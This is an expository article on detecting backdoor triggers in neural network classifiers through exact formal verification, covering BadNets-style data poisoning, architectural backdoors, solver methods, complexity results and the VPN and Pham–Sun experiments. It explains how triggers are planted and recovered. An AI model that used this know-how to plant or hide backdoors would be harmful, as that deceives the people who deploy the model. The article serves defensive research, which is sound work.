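# Exact verification as a check for backdoors and planted triggers in neural networks

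## What a backdoor is and what an exact verifier does

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone planted and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a pattern or condition the planter chose. On other inputs the network behaves like a normally trained one. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because testers do not know the trigger, so their test inputs do not contain it. Another approach is formal verification, which proves statements about programs instead of sampling their behaviour. A researcher treats the network as a mathematical function, states the claim that no trigger of a certain kind exists, and runs a solver that tries either to prove the claim or to find a trigger that refutes it.

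The usual test bed is an image classifier, a network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained classifiers to return "7" for any image with a small white square in the bottom right corner, whatever digit it shows. The square is the trigger, and 7 is the target label, the output the planter wants for every input with the trigger. One of these networks, with ten layers of ten units each, labelled 92.0% of clean test images correctly. Its attack success rate, the share of inputs that receive the target label once the trigger is added, was 99.9%.

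The success rate depends on which images it includes. About one MNIST image in ten shows a 7, so a network that doesn't respond to the square could still score near 10%. In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) exclude images that the network misclassifies or already assigns to the target label. They also set a minimum success rate, such as 80% or 90%, because backdoors in practice rarely work on every image.

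### How a backdoor gets into a network

The training recipe for the white-square networks goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considers outsourced training. A customer sends a network design to a contractor, receives the trained weights (the numbers that fix what the network computes), and checks little more than the accuracy on held-out examples. The easy way to build a backdoor would be to add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the honest output, but the contractor can't do this because they must deliver the customer's own design. They have to find weights that make the one network both perform its normal task and respond to the trigger.

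Gu and colleagues found such weights by adding stamped copies of training images, with false labels, to the training set. Their MNIST triggers were a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels. Some of their networks labeled stamped images of one chosen digit as another, and others labeled every stamped digit as the next one up. With the single pixel as trigger, they trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs of digits. The networks failed to give the planter's label on at most 0.09% of stamped images. Their error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a customer who checked only accuracy would have accepted all 90. The same method worked on road signs. When the researchers put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, a backdoored detector reported a speed limit with 95% confidence.

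A dishonest trainer can alter the training data, change training settings such as the learning rate, or write in weights by hand, and Gu and colleagues allow for all three. Poisoning, in the narrow sense, means planting a backdoor through altered training examples alone, so someone who supplies data can do it without touching the training code or the weights. Some of the BadNets experiments went beyond this, because they needed a different step size or batch size for training to converge. An attacker can also change the network's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers reset all the weights and retrained on clean images. A backdoor built into the architecture kept an attack success rate of 96.2%, while a BadNets-style one fell below 2%.

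A verifier works on the finished network, so how a backdoor got in makes little difference, provided the analyst has the network as it will actually run. The analyst needs white-box access, meaning access to all the weights, because the weights become the constants in the solver's equations. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. They may find a trigger by chance, but they cannot rule one out by trying inputs, because some will always remain untried.

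### From a network to linear programs

Each unit in a network takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. The most common choice in verification work is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns its input z into max(z, 0). If the input is positive, the unit is "on" and passes it through unchanged. If the input is negative, the unit is "off" and outputs zero. Without ReLUs, finding the lowest output over a given range of inputs would be a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and fast algorithms for that have existed for decades. ReLUs make the network nonlinear, but once the solver fixes every unit as on or off, the network is linear again.

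*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how to turn a verification question into constraints for a solver. Every input, hidden value and output becomes a variable. The constraints encode the permitted inputs, the weighted sums and the ReLUs, and one more states that the desired property fails. Any assignment that satisfies all the constraints is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds for every permitted input.

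Their toy network illustrates this with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, two hidden units, a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), and the output y = −a − b. The property to prove is that y always exceeds −5, so the solver looks for a point where y ≤ −5. With a on and b off, y equals −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4. With a off and b on, y equals x₁ + x₂, which is also at least −4. The units can be both on or both off only where x₁ + x₂ = 0, and there y is 0. None of the four linear programs reaches −5, so the property is proved. If the property were instead that y always exceeds −3, the solver could return the counterexample x₁ = x₂ = 2, where y is −4.

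To check for a trigger, Pham and Sun fix the pixels outside the patch at a given image's values and let each pixel inside the patch take any permitted value. They also require the network to output the target label. The same patch values must work across many images, so the problem is larger than the usual one about a single image.

Each unit that could be either on or off doubles the number of combinations. Fifty such units give up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about 1.1 quadrillion, which would take some 36 years to check on a machine that solved a million linear programs a second. Many of these combinations are contradictory, though, and many units turn out to be fixed on or off. To find the fixed units, a verifier first computes bounds on the input to each unit. For every permitted input, a unit is off if its upper bound is at or below zero and on if its lower bound is at or above zero. The verifier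 only has to split the remaining units into cases. Even so, the general problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

### Searching the cases

Satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, combines a logical search over yes-or-no choices with a specialised procedure for arithmetic. If such a solver treats each ReLU as a plain either-or choice, n units can produce 2ⁿ sub-problems, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, report that this happens in practice as well as in theory. Their solver postpones the choice by representing each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, which may temporarily violate the ReLU function. It repairs violated linear constraints with the simplex method, the classical algorithm for linear programs, then repairs a violated ReLU, which may break the linear constraints again. The solver splits a ReLU into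 an on case and an off case only when that ReLU has needed repair too often. With this method they proved several properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Those networks have 300 ReLUs each, so checking every combination would involve about 10⁹⁰ cases.

Mixed-integer programming lets general optimisation software choose whether each ReLU is on or off. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) consider a ReLU whose input z lies between a known negative number l and a known positive number u. They add a variable d, which is either 0 or 1, and require the output r to satisfy r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·d and r ≤ z − l·(1 − d). Setting d = 0 forces r to zero, and setting d = 1 forces r to equal z, so the four inequalities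 reproduce the ReLU exactly. Tighter bounds l and u can greatly reduce the search. On an MNIST classifier trained for robustness, with pixel changes of at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the software examined fewer than two nodes of its search tree per image on average. When the researchers computed the bounds as if every pixel could take any value, the average rose to about 650.

For each case, branch and bound replaces every undecided ReLU with looser linear constraints and computes a lower bound on the output. If the bound clears the threshold, the case and all its sub-cases are finished. Otherwise, the solver tries concrete inputs to find a counterexample. If it finds none, it splits the case by dividing the input range or fixing one more ReLU. Bunel and colleagues show that Reluplex is a special case of this scheme. In the toy network, well-chosen looser constraints make splitting unnecessary,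 because a is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b is at most (4 − x₁ − x₂)/2, so a + b is at most 4 and y is at least −4. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition, runs branch and bound on graphics processors and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### What the answers mean

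The looser constraints describe an over-approximation, a set that contains every real output and possibly others. A cruder over-approximation for the toy network treats a and b separately. Each lies between 0 and 4, so y lies between −8 and 0. The real outputs range from −4 to 0, and −8 never occurs because a and b cannot both be 4. We can't tell from the wider range alone whether y stays above −5. If every output in an over-approximation satisfies the property, the network does too, but a violation may come from an output the network never produces. Pham and Sun face the same problem with triggers. Their solver can return a spurious patch, one that satisfies the loosened constraints but fails on the actual network, so they test each patch before accepting it.

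A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if it proves every true property when given enough time. An exact verifier is both. Bounds from over-approximation are sound but incomplete, and *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that splitting makes them complete. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit resolves only some of its queries, like an incomplete one, though a longer limit lets it resolve more. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, treats the network as a black box and estimates the range of outputs from samples and local searches. Its developer describes its verdicts that no violation exists as high-confidence but unsound.

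A tool returns one of three answers: proved, counterexample or unknown. Solver papers often write "unsat" for proved, because the solver looked for a violation and showed that the constraints cannot be satisfied. For a trigger query, "proved" means that no trigger of the stated kind exists, and a counterexample is a trigger. "Unknown" is no evidence of safety. Under the competition rules, a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, unknown earns none, and a wrong result loses 150. When tools disagree, the organisers put the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because they can check its counterexample by running the network on it. A "proved" answer on its own cannot be checked this quickly, so anyone who relies on it also relies on the verifier being correct.

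### A trigger that nobody planted

All of these answers concern the function that the network computes, so they can show that a trigger exists but not that somebody planted it. Pham and Sun trained their networks on clean data, with no backdoor. In one small network, which used the smooth tanh function in place of ReLU, their method still found 3-by-3-pixel patches for the target labels 2 and 5 that met the required success rate of 80%. They call the result slightly surprising and tentatively suggest that it comes from the fairly low threshold combined with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one change that causes errors when added to many different inputs, whether or not anyone planted it. Gu and colleagues had earlier described such altered inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, in contrast to a backdoor, which an attacker introduces. A universal perturbation need not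 push every input towards the same label, but one that does so often enough passes the solver's test for a trigger, just as a planted pattern would.

A proof that no trigger of a given kind exists also shows that nobody planted a working one of that kind, but finding a trigger does not show that anyone planted it. Even in a poisoned network, the solver may find a different trigger from the planted one. The patches that Sun and colleagues recovered did not always match the white square in pixel values or position. An investigator who wants to know whether a supplier cheated therefore needs other evidence, such as stamped and mislabelled images in the training set. A user who only wants to know whether the network is safe to deploy has less need to know whether a trigger was planted, since an attacker who discovers an accidental trigger can exploit it too.

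## Writing "no trigger exists" as a formal question, and how hard it is

Before a solver can prove that no trigger exists, someone has to define a trigger by specifying which inputs it must work on, how many of those it may fail on, and whether it may change from one input to the next. These choices affect how useful a proof is and how hard it is to obtain.

Let f(x) be the label the network returns for input x, y* the target label, and T the set of values the patch may take. For each τ in T, let x[τ] be the input x with τ written over the patch pixels.

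A classifier small enough to solve by hand shows how the definitions differ. Its input has two ordinary pixels, x₁ and x₂, and one patch pixel, t, all between 0 and 1. It returns the target label whenever 12·ReLU(t − 0.8) − x₁ − x₂ is positive. Up to t = 0.8, the patch pixel has no effect and the classifier never returns the target label. Above 0.8, the patch pixel can trigger the target label, but it must be brighter when the ordinary pixels are brighter.

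### Which inputs the patch must work on

Most verification work concerns robustness around one input x, meaning that small changes to x do not change its label. Formally, f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖x′ − x‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel. For the image (0.2, 0.3) with t = 0, changing every pixel by up to 0.8 cannot raise t above 0.8, so the image cannot receive the target label. This limit is eight times the one in the MNIST experiment by Tjeng and colleagues. But setting t = 1 gives every possible image the target label, so a proof about small changes to the whole image does not rule out a trigger that makes a large change to a few pixels.

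For triggers, the relevant form of robustness lets the patch pixels change freely and keeps the other pixels fixed. An image x is robust in this sense if f(x[τ]) ≠ y* for every patch τ in T. The image (0.2, 0.3) is not, because any t above 0.8 + 0.5/12 (about 0.842) gives it the target label.

A trigger has to work on more than one image. Sun and colleagues take a finite sample S of test images that the network classifies correctly, and count the network as successfully poisoned if one patch sends all of them to the target label. The sample has no trigger if no τ in T gives f(x[τ]) = y* for every x in S. If the sample is (0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5), the second image gets the target label only when t is above about 0.883, which is also enough for the first, so any such t is a trigger for the sample.

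The most demanding kind of trigger must work on every input in a region A, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Absence on the region means that there is no τ in T such that f(x[τ]) = y* for every x in A. In the example, the hardest image is (1, 1), and t must exceed about 0.967 for the trigger to work on it. So t = 0.9 is a trigger on the sample but not on the region. It gives the two sampled images scores of 0.7 and 0.2, but gives (1, 1) a score of −0.8.

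A proof that no trigger exists for a sample also holds for the whole region, because any patch that works on the region works on every sample from it. If the hardware limited t to 0.88, no patch would work on both sampled images, so none would work on every image in the region. Similarly, if no patch works on a particular image, none works on every image in a sample that contains it. The converse fails because each image in a sample may have a patch that works on it even when no single patch works on all of them.

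### Misses, and triggers that change with the input

Suppose instead that the hardware limits t to 0.95. No trigger exists on the region, because (1, 1) keeps its label. But t = 0.95 works whenever x₁ + x₂ is below 1.8, which covers 98% of images if the two ordinary pixels are independent and uniformly distributed. A definition that requires a trigger to work on every image would therefore pass this network, even though an attacker could succeed on almost all of them.

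Sun and colleagues allow for this by tolerating k misses. A patch τ is a trigger if f(x[τ]) = y* for every x in some subset S′ of the sample S, where |S| − |S′| = k. Pham and Sun's minimum success rate on a chosen test set serves the same purpose. Tolerating misses lets more patches count as triggers, so a proof that no trigger exists rules out more patches. With one miss allowed on the two-image sample, every t above 0.842 counts. On the region, requiring a 90% success rate lowers the threshold from 0.967 to about 0.929, again for uniformly distributed pixels.

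With the tolerance, showing that no trigger exists for the sample no longer shows that none exists for the region. A patch that works on 90% of the region may, by chance, work on only 80% of the images in the sample. Extending the result from the sample to the region therefore requires a statistical argument, which Pham and Sun make by testing random batches of images.

Pham and Sun also require the same patch at the same position on every image. Some attacks don't fit this definition, for example those that apply an image filter or choose the patch's position to suit each image. Pham and Sun say their approach can support some of these if the trigger is a known function of the original image. They leave the general case out of scope because ordinary adversarial attacks on single images are already a restricted form of it.

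If the patch may vary freely from image to image, the attacker's condition becomes: for every x in A there is a τ in T such that f(x[τ]) = y*. This reverses the order of "for every" and "there is". The reversal makes no difference in the example, because a larger t is never worse and t = 1 works for every image. But suppose the network output the target label exactly when t was within 0.1 of x₁. Then t = x₁ would work for each image, but no single t would work for all of them. A proof that no fixed trigger exists would be correct for this network, but it would not protect against an attacker who can choose the patch after seeing the image.

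If even one image in the region resists every patch, the network has no freely varying trigger in this strict sense. This property is stronger than the absence of a fixed trigger, but it is still a weak guarantee because all the other images may be vulnerable. Here too, a useful definition would have to specify what share of images must resist.

### Why one image is already hard

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. An NP-complete question is one of the hardest in the class, because every other NP question translates into it. The standard example is 3-SAT, the question of whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

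Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into a question about a ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and 1 − x stands for "not x". A clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃), which is 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The network outputs the sum of these clause values, which equals the number of clauses exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula, so finding such an input solves 3-SAT.

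Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added ReLUs meant to allow only values within a small ε of 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out that these ReLUs exclude nothing, since an input of 2ε also passes. They instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repair the proof that the question belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed the input itself as the certificate, without showing that a suitable input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the on-or-off state of every ReLU. This leaves only a linear program to solve, and linear programs with rational coefficients have solutions of manageable length. The original claim of NP-completeness therefore stands, despite the flaws in its proof.

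Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, with each input confined to the range from 0 to 1. Every such input differs from a uniform grey image by at most ½ in each pixel, so the hard problem is to find a counterexample to robustness around that image. They also prove hardness for networks with more layers whose weights and biases take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

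A counterexample is a short certificate that a network is not robust, but nobody knows a short certificate for the claim that no counterexample exists. Questions whose "no" answers have short certificates form the class co-NP, and proving robustness is co-NP-complete.

### A finite sample stays in NP

Checking a finite sample instead of one image makes the problem larger but leaves it in the same complexity class. The formula contains one copy of the network for each image, with that image's ordinary pixels fixed and the patch variables shared across all copies. A trigger for the sample is an assignment to the patch variables that makes every copy return the target label. In the worked example, the two copies give the conditions 12·ReLU(t − 0.8) > 0.5 and 12·ReLU(t − 0.8) > 1, with the same t in both. A certificate lists the on-or-off states of the ReLUs in all copies, and one linear program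 checks it. If the definition allows the trigger to fail on some images, the certificate also lists those images.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves a lemma that covers this case and many others, for networks built from ReLUs or other piecewise linear functions. The difficulty depends on how often "there is" and "for all" alternate in the question. Here "for all x in S" adds no alternation, because S is a finite list of images that can be written out one by one. The sample question is also NP-hard, since the sample may contain a single image and the patch may cover most of it.

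### A whole region is one level harder

A region contains far too many images to copy. The question is now whether some patch makes the target label win on every image in the region. In the worked example, t = 0.9 is easy to refute with the image (1, 1). The value t = 0.97 does work, but proving this requires showing that no image defeats it, which in a large network is itself a co-NP-complete problem. Running the network on a few images can confirm a trigger for a finite sample, but not for a region.

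Such questions fall within the polynomial hierarchy. NP and co-NP form its first level, and questions of the form "there is a τ such that for all x" belong to Σ₂ᵖ, a class at the second level. Wurm's paper, a single-author preprint from September 2026, proves that finding a trigger on a region is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each patch pixel takes values from a finite list. Wurm discloses that a large language model helped propose definitions and draft arguments, and says he checked every proof. The main reduction is short enough for a reader to follow in full.

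Deciding whether a trigger exists is in Σ₂ᵖ when the patch's values come from a finite list. Such a patch is short enough to guess, and checking that every image carrying it receives the target label is in co-NP. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that can be solved by a guess followed by a co-NP check.

To prove hardness, Wurm starts from a 3-SAT formula whose variables are split into two groups, u and v. Deciding whether there is a setting of u for which no setting of v satisfies the formula is known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Wurm builds a network M that, on inputs of 0 and 1, outputs the number of satisfied clauses. Rounding each value of a fractional input to 0 or 1 never lowers this output. The patch pixels hold u and the ordinary pixels hold v. One label has the score M, and the target label has the constant score m − ½, where m is the number of clauses. The target label therefore has the higher score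 exactly when at least one clause fails, so a trigger is a setting of u for which some clause fails whatever v is.

For example, the formula could have two clauses, "u or v" and "u or not v", with u repeated so that each clause has three entries. The target label's score is 1.5. With a patch value of u = 1, both clauses hold, so M is 2 and the network does not predict the target label. With u = 0, the image v = 1 satisfies only the first clause and v = 0 satisfies only the second, so M never exceeds 1. The network therefore predicts the target label on every image, which makes u = 0 a trigger.

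### Why the list of pixel values matters

Wurm's proof depends on the finite list. The network M treats a pixel value z as "true" to the degree 2z − 1 and "false" to the degree 1 − 2z, both clipped to the range 0 to 1. At z = ½ both degrees are zero, so an attacker who can choose any real number can pick a value that counts as neither. Wurm's example is the single clause "u or not u or u", which holds for both truth values. Neither 0 nor 1 is a trigger there, but u = ½ lowers M's output to 0, below the target label's score of ½, so the target label wins.

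The reduction therefore fails for real-valued patches. The real-valued question is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but it is not known whether it is among the hardest in that class.

Digital images usually have 256 levels per pixel, so a finite list of pixel values is the natural choice. But level 127 out of 255 is about 0.498, which is close enough to ½ to serve as a trigger in the same one-clause network. The hardness result can be extended to 256 levels by making M switch from "false" to "true" entirely between levels 127 and 128 on the patch pixels, so that every available patch value counts as one or the other.

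Many backdoor scanners treat pixel values as continuous so they can use gradients to reconstruct a trigger. They often return patterns that nobody planted. Wurm suggests this may be because the patterns contain values between the levels a real pixel can take, but no experiment supports this. The explanation also looks weak for ordinary images, because 256 levels include one close to almost any value a continuous search might find. Universal perturbations, which can act as triggers in clean networks, explain the unplanted patterns without involving rounding.

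### Can many robustness checks replace the search?

A scanner probably cannot always settle the trigger question on a region by calling an existing robustness verifier a polynomial number of times and combining the answers. If it could, a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would be solvable in polynomial time with access to an NP solver, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to the class of problems solvable that way. Most complexity theorists do not expect this. Wurm concludes that a complete scanner cannot avoid the search over candidate triggers, which programs such as Neural Cleanse carry out heuristically.

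The theorem concerns patches that grow with the problem, since the reduction uses one patch pixel for every variable in u. A patch of fixed size has a constant number of possible values, so trying them all takes a constant number of verifier calls, and the question drops back to co-NP. Trying them all is still impractical, because a 3-by-3 greyscale patch has 256⁹ possible values, about 4.7 × 10²¹, for each position.

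Wurm also describes the theorem as a lower bound for Pham and Sun's method. This overstates the result, because Pham and Sun define the success rate on a chosen test set. If the test set is part of the problem, anyone can check a proposed patch by stamping it on each image and counting the successes, so their question is in NP. The extra difficulty arises only when a trigger has to work on every input in a region, including images that look like noise and no user would submit.

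The version that matters most to a defender concerns a patch's success rate over a region, and its exact difficulty is not known. It involves measuring the share of inputs on which the patch works, and Wurm lists such counting problems as open. The version in which the patch may vary with the input is also partly open. When the patch is a small change to the whole image, deciding whether every input in a region has some change that alters its label is in Π₂ᵖ, the class for "for all, there is" questions at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but nobody has proved a matching lower bound.

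### Random noise does not remove the difficulty

Networks that encode logical formulas have carefully chosen weights, so a little random noise might turn these hard cases into easy ones. Smoothed analysis is a way to test this. An adversary picks the worst problem, random noise disturbs its numbers, and the analyst averages the running time over the noise. Smoothed analysis helped to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice although its worst case is slow.

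*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers ReLU networks after independent Gaussian noise is added to every weight and bias and the results are clipped and rounded. It shows that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. This holds even with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005). The paper is a single-author technical report produced with substantial use of language-model tools.

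The proof relies on a known theorem that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the m clauses. Soltanalian turns each formula into a network whose highest output is (m − u)/3, where u is now the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. The highest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30, so a threshold halfway between them leaves a margin of m/60, about 0.017m, on each side. The noise affects up to 14m + 4 parameters, but its average effect on the output is at most about 0.009m. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore give a fast way to tell the two kinds of formula apart.

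Soltanalian also tested how margin and noise grow together, using small networks of 32 ReLUs that a program could optimise exhaustively. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.042, far above the level in the theorem, left the correct answer unchanged in 69.5% of cases for one such network and in 99.1% for combinations of 128. At 0.063 the noise shifted the outputs systematically, and adding more networks no longer brought the share of unchanged answers close to 100%.

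The worst case matters more than usual for backdoors, because a dishonest supplier chooses the weights. If a customer adds noise of this size to a delivered network, exact verification is still not guaranteed to become fast. But Soltanalian's hard networks encode formulas and do not classify anything useful, so the theorem does not show that a working image classifier can be made this hard to verify. Worst-case hardness also does not show that any particular planted backdoor is hard to find. Researchers use cryptographic assumptions to support that claim.

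### Easy instances remain

NP-completeness and Σ₂ᵖ-completeness describe how hard the problem is for the hardest networks in a family. Sälzer and Lange's argument implies that the problem is easy for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The number of on-or-off combinations is then also limited, so solving a linear program for each takes polynomial time. Soltanalian lists a limit on the number of undecided ReLUs among the conditions that could still allow fast algorithms, along with a fixed number of inputs, special architectures, and wide margins that result from training. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore or discard many ReLUs during the search, which reduced the search space by an order of magnitude or more.

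Soltanalian's list also includes monotonicity, which makes the worked example easy. The target label's score never falls as t rises and always falls as x₁ or x₂ rises, so the best patch is t = 1 and the hardest image is (1, 1). Running the network once on that patch and image gives a score of 0.4, which is positive, so a trigger exists for the whole region.

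## Solver experiments on patch triggers

In 2022 two research groups used solvers to check networks trained on real images for triggers. According to Pham and Sun, the only earlier method that could certify anything against backdoors added random noise during training. It had covered triggers of at most two pixels, on a two-layer network with two labels. VPN, the program by Sun and colleagues, runs a verifier on one image at a time, then tests each resulting patch on the other images. Pham and Sun combine several images into one query by loosening the constraints, then use statistics to extend the answer to a whole test set.

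### How VPN searches

VPN takes a network, a sample of correctly classified images, a patch size and the maximum number k of misses, which are images that don't get the label the trigger is meant to cause. Its inner routine works on one image, one patch position and one label. It replaces the pixels in the patch with variables and uses the verifier to search for values that make the network assign that label to the image. If the verifier proves that no such values exist, the routine stops working on this combination. If the verifier returns values, the routine writes them over the same position in the other images and counts the misses. If there are at most k misses, the patch is a trigger and the search ends. Otherwise the routine adds a constraint that excludes only these values and runs the verifier again.

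The outer routine tries every position and label for the first image, then for the second, and so on. Once more than k images have yielded no trigger, VPN reports that the network is free of poisoning. It can stop because a trigger that fails on at most k images must work on at least one of any k + 1 images, and a complete search from that image would have found it.

This design lets VPN use any verifier that handles a single image, and each query stays as small as an ordinary robustness query, but VPN may need many calls. In the two-pixel classifier from the previous section, with the images (0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) and no misses allowed, the first image gets the target label for any t above about 0.842, and the second for any t above about 0.883. Working on the first image, the verifier may return t = 0.85, which fails on the second. The next call excludes only 0.85, so the verifier may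 return 0.851, then 0.8511. If pixels can take any real value, the calls may never reach a working patch. With 256 levels per pixel, the number of possible patches is finite, but a 3-by-3 patch has 256⁹ combinations and each call excludes only one. A single query with a copy of the network for each image would be larger, but it would find a working value such as t = 0.9 in one call.

### The triggers VPN found

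For the handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues ran VPN on two white-square networks, one with ten layers of 10 units and one with ten layers of 20. They drew 16 images, searched for 3-by-3 patches and limited the inner routine to 1,800 seconds per combination. They used Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, as the verifier. They set k to 15, so finding a patch that worked on even one of the 16 images ended the search.

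The patches did much better than this setting required. The table gives attack success rates for the four patches that Sun and colleagues present, all with target label 7. The last two columns are for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. These networks have 75,242 and 746,138 parameters, and the researchers poisoned both with the same white square.

| Patch | Found on | 10-unit network | 20-unit network | Smaller convolutional | Larger convolutional |
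|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10-unit network | 95.7% | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| B | 10-unit network | 96.7% | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| C | 10-unit network | 96.7% | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| D | 20-unit network | 97.3% | 94.7% | 70.2% | 81.1% |

On the convolutional networks, the white square itself succeeded on about 99% of images. The recovered patches succeeded much less often, but even the lowest rate, 39.9%, is about four times the share of images that show a 7. Sun and colleagues call the patches examples and do not say how many searches they ran, so the table does not show how often VPN returns a patch that works on one image and few others.

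The second test used photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The planted trigger was a Firefox logo in the top left corner, which made the networks classify every image as "turn right". Marabou could not handle these convolutional networks, so the researchers switched to the verifier nnenum. It took 5,108 seconds (about 85 minutes) to return a patch for the smaller network, which has 139,515 parameters. That patch made the network classify just over 30% of the test images as "turn right". The figure was 60% on a larger network with 494,251 parameters.

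### Transfer from small networks to large ones

Verifiers cannot handle large networks, so Sun and colleagues use transfer, the tendency of an attack on one network to work on another. An investigator trains a small network on the same data as the large one, uses the verifier to find a trigger for the small network, and tests that trigger on the large one. If the data contain stamped images, both networks should learn to respond to the stamp.

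This suits a customer who trains a network on data from an untrusted supplier. It is less useful to the customer in the BadNets scenario, who receives finished weights from a contractor and may never see the altered images. If the contractor wrote the backdoor into the weights by hand, it would not reappear in a network trained on clean data. Sun and colleagues say that transfer doesn't always require the training data, but they don't explore this further.

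Transfer is also more useful for finding triggers than for ruling them out. Testing a patch from the small network on the large one takes seconds, but a proof that the small network has no trigger does not show that the large one has none. Sun and colleagues suggest that existing theories of transfer could give a condition under which the proof would also hold for the large network, but they do not derive one.

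They also ran VPN on networks they had trained on clean digits. It found a patch for target label 2 that worked on 57.3% of images in one small network and 68.2% in another, although only about one image in ten shows a 2. This accidental trigger succeeded more often than the patch VPN found in the poisoned traffic-sign network did on that network. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a recovered patch's success rate whether someone poisoned the data.

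Whether a patch works on other networks might be a better clue to whether it was planted. The patches from the clean small networks did not work on clean convolutional ones, while those from the poisoned networks did. Sun and colleagues suggest that an accidental trigger depends on the network's structure, whereas a planted one comes from the data, which all the networks share. They included an image of only one accidental trigger and did not test the explanation, so it remains a hypothesis.

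### Can VPN prove that no trigger exists?

When k is 15 and there are 16 images, VPN can declare a network free of poisoning only if each of the 16 images resists every patch at every position for every label. A network with no shared trigger could still fail this test because changing a few pixels makes it classify one badly written 4 as a 9. With this setting, VPN also accepts the first patch the verifier returns, so the digit experiment never used the step that rejects a patch and looks for another.

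The published pseudocode tries every label, including the one the image already has. With k = 15, leaving the pixels unchanged would then count as a trigger, so the program presumably skips that label.

Timeouts are a more serious problem because the inner routine returns the same answer when it runs out of time as when the verifier has proved that no patch works. A verdict that includes timeouts is therefore unsound, and VPN would need a separate "unknown" answer to avoid this. Sun and colleagues give the image size as 24 by 24 pixels, so a 3-by-3 patch has 484 possible positions and, with ten labels, each image needs 4,840 searches. If every search ran to its limit, one image would take about 100 days, and VPN would then count it as an image without a trigger.

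Sun and colleagues report no run that ended with the verdict that a network was free of poisoning. VPN found triggers in the poisoned networks and in clean ones. The experiments therefore support using VPN to find triggers, with ordinary testing to confirm them. In an August 2022 preprint of the paper, they likewise describe the verifier's counterexamples as "potential triggers that we validate through testing".

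### Several images in one query

Pham and Sun look for a single patch that works on a whole batch of images. They write the trigger constraints for each image and join them into one formula that uses the same patch variables for every image.

Exact constraints for so many copies of a network would be too many for a solver to handle, so Pham and Sun over-approximate each copy with DeepPoly. For every unit, DeepPoly keeps lower and upper linear expressions in the previous layer's values, along with numerical bounds on the unit's own value. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) explains that methods of this kind represent a ReLU exactly if it is always on or always off. These methods compute the numerical bounds by back-substitution, which repeatedly replaces each unit with its expression in the previous layer until only input pixels remain.

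In the two-pixel classifier, the input to the ReLU is t − 0.8, which ranges from −0.8 to 0.2. DeepPoly bounds the ReLU's output below by 0 and above by the line 0.2t, which is exact only at t = 0 and t = 1. The score of the target label, 12·ReLU(t − 0.8) − x₁ − x₂, is then at most 2.4t − x₁ − x₂. Under this bound, (0.2, 0.3) could receive the target label for any t above 0.208, and (0.5, 0.5) for any t above 0.417. A solver may therefore return t = 0.5, but this patch is spurious because the real ReLU outputs 0 there, giving real scores of −0.5 and −1.

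The same bounds can still prove that no trigger exists. If the hardware limits t to 0.88, the ReLU's output is at most 0.08. The score for (0.5, 0.5) is then at most 12 × 0.08 − 1 = −0.04, so no patch works on both images.

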